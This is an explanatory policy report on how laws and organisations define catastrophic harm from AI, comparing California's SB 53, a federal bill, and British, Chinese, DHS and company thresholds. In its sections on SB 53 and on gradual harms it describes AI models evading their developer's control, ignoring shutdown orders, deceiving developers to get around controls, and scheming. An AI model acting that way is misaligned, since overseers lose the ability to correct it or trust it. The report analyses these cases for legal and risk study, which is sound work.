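# Defining catastrophic harm from AI at the national level: deaths, property damage and gradual harms

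## What a definition of catastrophic harm does

Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and researchers who deal with severe harm from AI need a rule for which harms count as catastrophic. Such a rule can determine whether a developer must report to the state, or which scenarios a risk study covers. Most of the rules that national lawmakers have proposed for AI set a threshold for the number of people killed or seriously injured, or for the amount of property destroyed.

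California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, limits catastrophic risk to a "single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). This covers a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without human oversight and that destroys $2 billion of property. It doesn't cover a country's courts and press losing their independence over ten years, with AI contributing substantially, because no single incident in that decline meets the definition. Yet the decline, in which perhaps fabricated news crowds out real news and officials use cheap automated surveillance on their critics, could easily be worse for the country than the cyberattack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a national bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced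 in July, has the same thresholds and the same single-incident rule.

### Harm, risk and threshold

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out a framework for sorting AI harms. Under this framework, an AI harm requires an entity that suffers it (a person, a company, a piece of infrastructure), an actual or reasonably likely harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link exists if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. A self-driving Uber's killing of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 meets this test, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. A driverless train's collision with a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not, because staff caused it by not applying the brakes after a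 maintenance check. The test is manageable for a crash but much harder to apply to the decline of a country's courts, because nobody can observe how the courts would have fared over the same period without the AI.

The same framework separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is material, and a third party can watch it happen and later verify with certainty that it occurred. Death, injury, financial loss and damage to property are all tangible. Intangible harm generally cannot be directly observed, even when its causes and consequences can. A violent video may harm a child whether or not the child cries, and nobody can check for that harm later as they could for a broken arm. Hoffmann and Frase class harm to democratic norms as intangible, along with violations of rights and privacy. Laws with a numerical threshold usually count only part of what CSET calls tangible harm, namely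 death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property, which can together be called "concrete harm".

CSET made the split because its annotators, who had worked through about 100 AI incidents, agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, a Scottish soccer club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would see this as an inconvenience, and others as emotional distress to the fans or the referee. The split therefore sorts harms by how readily people agree that they happened, not by severity, which the 2023 framework did not measure.

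Intangible harm can also be checked. Hoffmann and Frase chose to record violations of rights and democratic norms partly because annotators could judge with enough certainty whether one had occurred or might occur. But they gave up on separating intangible harm that had happened from intangible harm that only could. That is a problem for anyone drafting a legal threshold, because it must be possible to tell when someone has crossed it.

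Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and a catastrophic risk can be an improbable one. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and call the top impact score "catastrophic". A national power outage gets that score although officials think it unlikely. A pandemic gets it with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years.

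California's law and the House bill set exact thresholds for severity, the number of casualties or sum of money at which a harm counts. For probability, they require only a "foreseeable and material" risk, with no percentage. Two developers could therefore agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing it is material.

### Three things "gradual" can mean

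British officials also divide national risks by speed. Acute risks are discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years, and the UK Government gives the evolving impact of AI as an example. Only acute risks receive the 1–5 impact score, so a chronic risk cannot be "catastrophic" in the official sense, however much damage it does. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, explains that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are systemic and have no clear end, so the lack of a score is not evidence that chronic risks are milder.

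How quickly a harm develops is separate from how tangible it is. Fraud is on the British list of chronic risks, though its victims can state exactly how much they lost. The 2026 register of acute risks adds serious disruption to the criminal justice system, though much of what people would lose, such as a timely trial and confidence in the courts, is intangible.

The word "gradual" itself covers at least three different things, and a definition can miss each of them for a different reason.

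Accumulated harm is concrete harm spread over many small incidents. In 2019, according to CSET, criminals used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to defraud a British firm of €220,000. Roughly four thousand frauds of that size would pass $1 billion. Each would have a victim, a date and a sum of money, and only the single-incident rule would keep the total from counting as catastrophic. Lawmakers could change this by adding up losses over a year, but they would then have to decide which losses to group together.

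A slow process can also end in a sudden disaster. Climate change, for example, makes severe floods more likely, but each flood is an acute event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a similar process for AI. Economic and strategic pressure leads people to give AI systems more resources and wider permissions in higher-stakes settings, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". From then on, a malfunction, or a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could be enough to cause a loss of control. A law about risk can in principle cover this build-up, because developers have to consider foreseeable incidents before they occur.

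*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises a case in which AI tools degrade public information. The state then copes worse with crises, which become more likely and more severe. The deaths in a later attack or epidemic could be counted, but a rule like California's would probably not count them against a model that had helped degrade the information, because that model may have had no part in the attack or epidemic itself.

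Gradual erosion of institutions is different again, because it may involve no disaster and no victims to count. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an extreme version in three steps: people transfer consequential authority to AI systems, lose meaningful influence over what happens, and finally lose any realistic means of getting it back. No step requires an acute disaster. The two add that delegation alone does not lead to this outcome, since people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise lists gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control among its six catastrophic risks. The decline of one country's courts and press is smaller than either of these and perhaps reversible, but it poses the same problem for a threshold,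 because there is no agreed unit for adding up the losses.

### National, global and existential

People use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. The death of everyone alive would be about eight orders of magnitude larger than the 51 deaths needed to cross California's threshold. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress enacted in 2022 as part of *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, has separate terms for different parts of this range. A catastrophic incident is a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Existential risk is the potential for human extinction.

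American law's definition of a catastrophic incident contains no numbers, and it extends beyond deaths and property damage to disruption of "national morale" and "government functions". It also allows for a sustained national impact over a prolonged period. But it probably would not cover a ten-year decline of the courts, because it still requires a disaster, and most people would not call a long series of small setbacks a disaster.

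Other writers define existential harm more broadly than Congress did. CNAS includes the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki add the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course, even if people survive in comfort. In every case, the harm is permanent. A country that loses its free press and rebuilds it twenty years later has suffered grave harm, perhaps a national catastrophe, but not an existential one. Even a global catastrophe may not be existential if enough people and capacity survive to restore what matters.

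"National level" can mean three things. One is harm that a nation suffers as a whole. Stix and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense when they sort AI scenarios by whether the economic damage would reach the threshold for a national-level event in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which US agencies use to compare threats to the country.

Catastrophic harm can also mean harm that requires a national response. On the scale in the CNAS primer, an emergency requires local crisis management, and a disaster requires regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response and is at first more than the state can manage. The same event could therefore be a catastrophe in a poor country and a disaster in a rich one.

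The phrase can also mean only that a national government drew the line, wherever it falls. If a frontier model gave a terrorist group help it could not have found elsewhere, and the group killed 60 people in one city with a chemical weapon, that would cross the line in the House bill. Yet most of the country would lose no lives, and the city and its state might well manage the medical response themselves. The decline of the courts harms the whole nation, but there is no emergency service to send and no numerical line to cross. California's law is not national on this reading, since a state legislature wrote it. It matters nationally because its numbers have reappeared in federal drafts, while Congress, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted in October 2026, had yet to pass a federal AI law.

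### The jobs of a definition

One use of these definitions is to trigger a legal duty or power. In California, a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk, and any frontier developer must report harm from such a risk within 15 days of discovering it. The House bill would use the same wording for more purposes. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the definition would govern reports and outside audits, and if the risk were also "imminent", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, at first for up to 45 days. A definition used this way has to be clear in advance, because developers face fines if they misjudge what it covers. Under the House bill, the fine for defying a suspension order would be up to $10 million a day.

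The size of the harm threshold matters differently for each power it triggers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would let the government have a model blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* relayed reporters' view that these are high standards. They are also close to California's standards for making a company write a report. It seems odd to require about the same amount of harm for a report as for blocking a model, although one could answer that the draft bill is stricter because the risk must be imminent.

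A definition can also set the scope of a study. The 2022 Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote a report for that assessment using the Act's definitions. A harm confined to the United States, however severe, does not meet the Act's definition of a global catastrophe. Stix and colleagues set their own scope and excluded human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". A risk's absence from these studies means only that the researchers did not assess it, though readers sometimes take such an absence as a sign that experts thought the risk small.

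Forecasters need a definition that lets people determine, by a given date, whether catastrophic harm has occurred. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss or, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported, "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". After five years, anyone will be able to check the number of deaths, and economists could probably agree on the financial loss. But fair-minded people could never agree on whether an intangible impact, such as weakened courts, was civilisational in scale.

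Planners want to rank risks so that they know what to prepare for. Exactness matters less for this purpose, and it helps to have different kinds of harm on one scale. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a severity table with such a scale. In the level just below "severe", it places the systematic undermining of democratic institutions alongside 1 to 99 deaths or $1 million to $100 million of damage. Many people would dispute that equivalence, but the table makes it visible, so planners can debate it.

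A threshold that suits one of these purposes can work badly for another. More than 50 casualties is a workable trigger for a report to the state, because it is low enough to catch serious trouble early and the developer can tell when an incident has passed it. It is nearly useless for ranking risks, because it puts an explosion that kills 60 people in the same class as a pandemic that kills two million. A threshold of a million deaths would separate the two, but if it were used for reporting, the developer would not have to report the explosion.

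## How large a harm must be to count as a national catastrophe

Governments, companies and researchers have never agreed on how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. Their thresholds for the gravest harms range from 30 deaths to more than 800 million people, and California's, at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, is near the bottom. A threshold depends partly on the country's size and wealth, but more on what action it requires.

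### Thresholds that governments use

*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), led by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), assessed the incidents that most threatened the country so that officials could decide which emergency capabilities to build. It lists 23 kinds of "national-level event" and sets a minimum level of harm for about half of them. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire qualifies if it causes more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyberattack on data qualifies if it causes at least $1 billion in losses, and one with physical effects qualifies if it causes $100 million in losses or a single death. A dam failure also qualifies if it kills one person. Accidental food contamination qualifies if it puts 100 people in hospital and requires a response from several states. DHS set no minimum for other events, including a nuclear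 attack by terrorists, so that the list could include events that kill few people but shock the whole country.

DHS set its thresholds to choose events for a planning list, not to define catastrophe. They could be low because including one event too many does little harm. They also vary by type of event in a way that would be awkward in a law. For example, a cyberattack by an AI model that cost $500 million would be a national-level event if it wrecked pumping stations, but not if it destroyed bank records. DHS said only that it had drawn on expert judgement and available data, which doesn't explain the tenfold difference between the two thresholds.

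The list covers only events with a distinct beginning and end. DHS left out chronic problems and political, economic and social trends, though it said future assessments should include the trends. Analysts looked at six kinds of consequence: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage. They reported each kind separately, never converted deaths into dollars, and gave no event an overall score. Officials could learn from the results that one hazard would kill more people and another would cost more, but they had to judge for themselves which was worse.

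When Stix and colleagues sorted AI scenarios against this assessment, they chose the $1 billion figure because it was the assessment's highest economic threshold, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The $100 million figure would have been just as official, but using it would not have changed which scenarios qualified. They found 12 scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough to estimate a cost for, and the lowest estimate was about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold they used.

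The UK government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives example figures for five levels of impact. The lowest level, "minor", covers 1 to 8 deaths and costs in the millions of pounds. The next three cover 9 to 40, 41 to 200, and 201 to 1,000 deaths. The highest, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. From one level to the next, deaths rise about fivefold and costs tenfold. The government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) has the same figures.

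An incident that only just crossed California's line would be moderate on this scale, because 51 deaths and $1 billion (roughly £750 million) both fall in the third of its five levels. The 2026 register includes a scenario of the kind that worries AI lawmakers, in which an attacker plants destructive software in a water company's control systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, officials rated it "moderate", meaning up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. If an AI model carried out that attack without human oversight and killed 150 people, California would class the harm as catastrophic, while Britain would class it as moderate, two levels lower.

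The British figures for deaths and costs are only examples, because officials score each risk on seven dimensions, which also include essential services, security, the environment and public behaviour. In 2026 the UK Government raised its rating for a failure of the water supply to "catastrophic" after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than officials had thought. A harm can therefore reach the top level without 1,000 deaths. Only six entries on the 2026 chart are at that level, out of 95 risks and scenarios in the whole register.

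China's highest grade for accidents has a much lower threshold. Regulations issued in 2007 by the State Council, China's cabinet, class a workplace accident as "particularly serious" if it causes at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct economic losses. The next two grades start at 10 and three deaths. A factory fire that killed 35 workers would be in the highest of China's four grades, but its death toll would put it in the second-lowest of Britain's five levels. China has about twenty times as many people as Britain, so a smaller population can't explain its lower threshold.

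### Thresholds that companies and researchers use

AI companies that give a number in their own policies have set it far above California's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding which model abilities need safeguards, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, tied the company's precautions to what its models could do. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and added that an AI model must have caused the harm directly. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 uses figures close to California's for a government's power to block a model.

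The gap between company and state thresholds may matter less for attacks with viruses than for cyberattacks. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people with a virus could probably also help someone kill 60, so safeguards against the larger harm would cover much of the smaller one. But many more attackers could cause $2 billion of damage with a cyberattack than could cause $200 billion, and a company that watched only for attacks on the larger scale could miss a model that made the smaller ones easy.

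Google DeepMind has not published a numerical threshold for severe harm. In 2025, its researchers described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. At the extremes, they counted human extinction as clearly severe but not a fatal crash of a self-driving car, because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. There is a good argument against letting a company decide how much harm society should tolerate. But excluding crashes because they are common overlooks that thousands of familiar accidents can do more damage than a single disaster of a new kind.

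*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The outside reviewers found no definition of severe harm in the argument and had to write their own. They drew partly on the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on protection against terrorism and hostile states. The authority rates a single incident as "severe" if it causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or billions of pounds in economic impact.

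Researchers who study threats to the whole world use much larger numbers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that an event that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not be a global catastrophe, but one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would be. They left the thousandfold range in between vague, and an epidemic that killed a million Americans would fall within it. A rough definition is enough for editors deciding what belongs in a book, but a developer facing a fine would need a more precise one.

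Other definitions set the threshold at about a tenth of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population across a wide area but still allows recovery. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, also used about 10%, but counted only deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 meets the first threshold but not the second, because it infected perhaps a third of the world's population and killed roughly 3–5%, or 50 to 100 million people.

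A tenth of the world's population is now about 820 million people, so even the death of everyone in the United States would fall below half of Grey and Segerie's threshold. They don't apply it strictly, since their examples of catastrophe include a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, and only India and China have a tenth of the world's people. The 10% threshold is of little use for defining a national catastrophe, but it shows that a risk far too small to count as catastrophic in one study can be far above the threshold in another.

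The table lists the thresholds roughly in order of size. Where a source has several levels, the table shows the highest, except for the National Protective Security Authority.

| Source | Year | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, "national-level event" | 2011 | $100 million for many natural hazards; $1 billion for a cyberattack on data; one death for a dam failure | Choosing events for national emergency planning |
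| China's State Council, "particularly serious" accident | 2007 | 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | Deciding who investigates a workplace accident |
| California, "catastrophic risk" | 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Deciding what AI developers must assess and report |
| UK National Protective Security Authority, "severe" | Cited in 2026 | 101–1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds | Assessing security risks |
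| UK government, "catastrophic" | 2025 | More than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds | Comparing risks and planning for emergencies |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Deciding which model abilities need safeguards |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Matching precautions to model abilities |
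| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | 2025 | No number | Setting the scope of safety research |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, "global catastrophe" | 2008 | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | Setting the scope of a field of study |
| Grey and Segerie, "catastrophic" | 2025 | About 10% of the world's population affected | Sorting AI risks by severity |

### Why the thresholds differ

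Thresholds differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Each one triggers a response, and the more burdensome or drastic the response, the higher the threshold tends to be. China's threshold of 30 deaths triggers an investigation, which is worth holding after any large industrial accident. If an AI company treated every model ability that might contribute to 30 deaths as catastrophic, it would have to restrict chemistry tutoring and driving directions, so it sets a threshold high enough that it has to guard only a few abilities.

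The threshold also depends on which level of government has to respond. Under the Chinese grades, the State Council or a body it authorises investigates "particularly serious" accidents, while provinces, cities and counties take the lower grades in turn. The central government therefore takes over from the provinces at roughly 30 deaths. In Britain, local forums of emergency services and councils plan for most emergencies, and central government gets involved at the top level. The UK government (2025), in an update on its response to the country's Covid-19 inquiry, described central plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out what the Cabinet Office will do and what it will leave to the department in charge of that risk. If Britain set the threshold at 30 deaths, the Cabinet Office would have more emergencies than it could handle.

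A threshold also has to produce a manageable number of cases, which depends partly on the size of the country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has cited official counts of disasters that each cost the United States more than $1 billion. There were 14 in 2018 and 27 in 2024, or about one every two weeks. If "national catastrophe" meant any event of that cost, it would include many hailstorms, and nobody could treat each one as a national emergency. The same $1 billion threshold is workable for triggering reports from AI developers, because incidents of that size involving AI have been rare.

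A single system can use both a high threshold and a low one. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, calls an industry "security-critical" if its worst accidents or attacks could kill at least thousands of people within months. Civil nuclear power, aviation and some research on dangerous pathogens meet this test, and Ortega argues that frontier AI will soon meet it too. Under this proposal, an AI developer would first write down its argument that a model poses no unacceptable danger to national security. It would then have 24 hours to tell the government about any event that weakened the argument, even if nobody had been hurt. The high threshold determines only which industries the rules cover. This avoids much of the trouble with a single threshold, though it gives developers a reason to write arguments so loose that few events could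 weaken them.

### Fifty deaths and $1 billion in two countries

The United States has about 342 million people and an economy of about $31 trillion a year. Malta, one of the smallest members of the European Union, has about 570,000 people and an economy of about $26 billion. California's two thresholds are therefore far larger relative to Malta's population and economy than to those of the United States.

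In the United States, 50 deaths would be about one in every 6.8 million people. About 50 people die on American roads every twelve hours. In Malta, 50 deaths would be one in 11,400 people, and many residents would know a victim or a victim's family. The same share of the American population would be 30,000 people, about ten times the number killed in the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Property damage of $1 billion equals 0.003% of annual output in the United States, or what the country produces in about 17 minutes. In Malta it equals nearly 4%, or two weeks of output. A loss of the same proportion in the United States would be about $1.2 trillion. These percentages give only a sense of scale, because the law counts damage to property built up over decades, while output is what a country produces in one year. Still, a country with a small output generally has less property to lose and less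 money to replace it.

A disaster could devastate one of the smallest countries without reaching the $1 billion threshold for property damage. When Hurricane Maria struck the Caribbean island of Dominica in 2017, the government's assessment put the physical damage at $931 million, about 1.6 times what the country had produced in the previous year. Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has about 10,000 people and an annual output of around $60 million, so even a disaster that destroyed all the property there might not reach the threshold.

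Scaling Britain's thresholds up to the size of the United States brings them close to OpenAI's. Britain has about 69 million people and an economy of roughly £3 trillion, so its "catastrophic" level starts at one death in 69,000 people or about 0.3% of output. In the United States those shares would be about 5,000 deaths or $100 billion. OpenAI's figures are similar, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Planners who ask what would be catastrophic for a large, rich country as a whole seem to arrive near these numbers. California's figures are about a hundred times smaller for both deaths and money, which is further reason to read them as a trigger for reporting and not as a judgement about what would be a national catastrophe. They are small even for California, which has an economy of more than $4 trillion.

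Unlike a threshold for deaths, a threshold in dollars also loses value with inflation. When Stix and colleagues adjusted the 2011 figure of $1 billion for inflation, it came to about $1.4 billion. With inflation of 3% a year, a threshold of $1 billion set today would be worth about $740 million in today's dollars after ten years, and the law would cover smaller and smaller incidents unless legislators raised the figure.

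### Defining catastrophe by capacity to cope

Another approach is to judge a harm by whether a society can cope with it, rather than by a numerical threshold. The scale in the CNAS primer, for example, ranks crises by the level of state response they need. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, took a similar approach in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

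The advantage of a definition based on capacity is that the threshold varies by country. Hurricane Maria was beyond what Dominica could handle alone, so it would count as a catastrophe there whatever the damage in dollars. Florida could absorb the same damage without much national attention. Unlike a death count, the definition also reflects how well a country can treat the injured. A hundred people with severe burns are a much worse problem for a country with ten specialised beds than for one with a thousand, and the definition would take this into account before anyone knew how many would die.

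However, the two definitions set different thresholds. CNAS means the capacity of a state, whereas the OECD's "community or society" could be a single town. An AI failure that overwhelmed a town's only hospital could therefore be a disaster under the OECD's definition even if it put little strain on the national government. The phrase "test or exceed" is also ambiguous about how severe the event must be. Any large fire tests a fire service, but few exceed what it can handle. Many more AI failures would count as disasters if they only had to test the capacity to cope than if they had to exceed it.

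The more serious difficulty is that the line depends on how well a country has prepared. Suppose an AI system managing the electricity grid fails in two similar countries and cuts the power for four days. A few dozen people die in the first country, where hospitals and water companies have working generators, and thousands die in the second, where they have none. The AI system made the same error in both places, but only the second country has a catastrophe. This is the right result for an emergency planner, since the second country is in more danger and ought to buy generators. The line is much harder to defend as a test of what an AI developer must prevent, because the developer's obligations would grow whenever a government neglected its hospitals.

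CNAS widens this dependence by including events that a state mismanages as well as those it could not have managed. A government could then turn an ordinary crisis into a catastrophe by handling it badly. CNAS also argues that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China, for reasons that include the Communist Party's record of mismanaging crises, its push to speed up AI development and its censorship of information about accidents. But the point about mismanagement is partly true by definition. If poor handling can make an event a catastrophe, a state that handles crises poorly will have more catastrophes, even if its AI systems fail no more often than other states' do.

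The limit of a state's capacity is also hard to identify in advance. Officials often learn it only during a crisis, and a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot look it up. AI may also change that limit. As the previous section described, degraded public information could leave a state less able to cope, and a definition based on capacity would then count smaller and smaller events as catastrophes as institutions weakened. One advantage is that the lower threshold would indirectly reflect the gradual harm, though this would become visible only when some other event tested the state.

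British officials have partly solved the problem of stating the line in advance. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they assess every scenario against the same impact criteria, which they designed to broadly match the planning assumptions in the national security assessment, such as how many casualties the country should prepare for. Officials chose the numbers with emergency response in mind but fixed them in advance, so anyone can check an event against them. The drawback is that someone has to update the numbers when the country's ability to respond changes.

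Another compromise is to set the threshold as a share of the economy. The European Union's Solidarity Fund, which helps member states pay for recovery, counts a natural disaster as "major" if the direct damage exceeds €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's gross national income. The percentage allows small members to qualify with smaller losses. For Malta it comes to roughly $150 million, which would be a minor loss for Germany. For the United States, 0.6% would be nearly $190 billion. National income, unlike capacity, is published, so a developer could calculate the threshold for any country before releasing a model.

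Proportional thresholds work less well for deaths. A threshold of one death per 100,000 people would require about 3,400 deaths in the United States, which is plausible for a national catastrophe. In Malta it would require only six, so a single minibus crash could count as a national catastrophe.

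## How United States law defines catastrophic risk from AI

American laws on frontier models set fixed thresholds for catastrophic risk that don't adjust for population or income. Three states have enacted such laws, all with nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Members of Congress have since copied the definition into federal bills, with small wording changes that would alter which incidents count.

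### California's definition, element by element

SB 53, as reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the law. Even a grave risk falls outside this definition if it lacks even one of these elements.

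The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The definition covers a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it applies to models the public has never used. For example, storing an unreleased model would create a risk if thieves could copy it from the company's servers and use it to build a weapon.

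A contribution can be material even if it is far from the main cause. If a group planning a chemical attack used a model to translate a hotel booking, the model's help would not be material. If the model corrected a mistake that had stopped the group from producing the weapon, that help almost certainly would be. A model that saves the group a month on work it would have finished anyway is a harder case. CSET's test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, so that help might not count. It might count under California's wording, but the act gives no test for deciding.

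The threshold combines deaths and serious injuries, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. Intangible property can count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

One of the three causal pathways is for a model to provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In this case, people can be in charge throughout, and the model need only advise them.

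The pathway for unsupervised crime is narrower because the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step therefore falls outside this pathway, even if the attack would have been impossible without the model. California's definition includes expert help with a nerve agent, but it has no similar provision for expert help with a computer virus.

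The remaining pathway is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. This requires no weapon or crime, so it could cover a model that kept running after being told to shut down and disabled a power grid, even if nobody understood why.

Ordinary accidents mostly fall outside all three. For example, a chemical plant might let a frontier model operate its valves, and the model might misread a sensor and release a gas that kills 200 people. In that case, nobody was making a weapon, the same error by a human operator would not be murder, and the model was doing its assigned job. The legislature's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", but the only malfunction that clearly fits the definition is a loss of control.

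Even without the single-incident rule, the law's pathways would exclude the gradual decline of courts or a free press. Officials who use AI to monitor their critics, for example, are neither building a weapon nor losing control of the model. To cover such a decline, legislators would have to add both a pathway and a way of measuring the harm.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. One lets a developer leave out information from its model that people can find elsewhere in "substantially similar form". The other source cannot be a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose AI that includes frontier models. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that assembles scattered facts from twenty public papers into one working method, because each fact would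 be public but the assembled method arguably would not be available in a similar form.

California's definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The second exclusion seems to add little, since the definition already requires a material contribution. It probably reassures developers, because other companies build thousands of products on their models.

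### What California's definition triggers

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on a developer's size, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines what they cover. Large developers must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how they test for catastrophic risk, protect models from theft and decide whether to release a model. When they release a new model, they must summarise their test results. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law gives no one the power to stop a model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

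The threshold for reporting incidents is lower in some cases. A developer must report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control that only damages property need not be reported unless it involves such deception or reaches the $1 billion threshold through a listed pathway.

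The definition also affects which employee disclosures SB 53 protects. The law covers staff responsible for handling safety incidents who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An engineer who warned that a model could kill 20 people would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, or show that the company had violated SB 53.

California requires an annual review of some of the act's definitions, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms that determine which models and developers the law regulates. The department must consider new evidence and international standards, but it does not have to review the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion or the pathways. The legislature could still change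 these at any time, but the act requires no regular review of which harms the law covers.

### How the wording developed

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made much more use of its definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the June 2024 version, which defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed autonomously. The cyberattacks could be a single incident or "multiple related incidents". A final category covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, which would have included the accident at the chemical plant.

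SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53.

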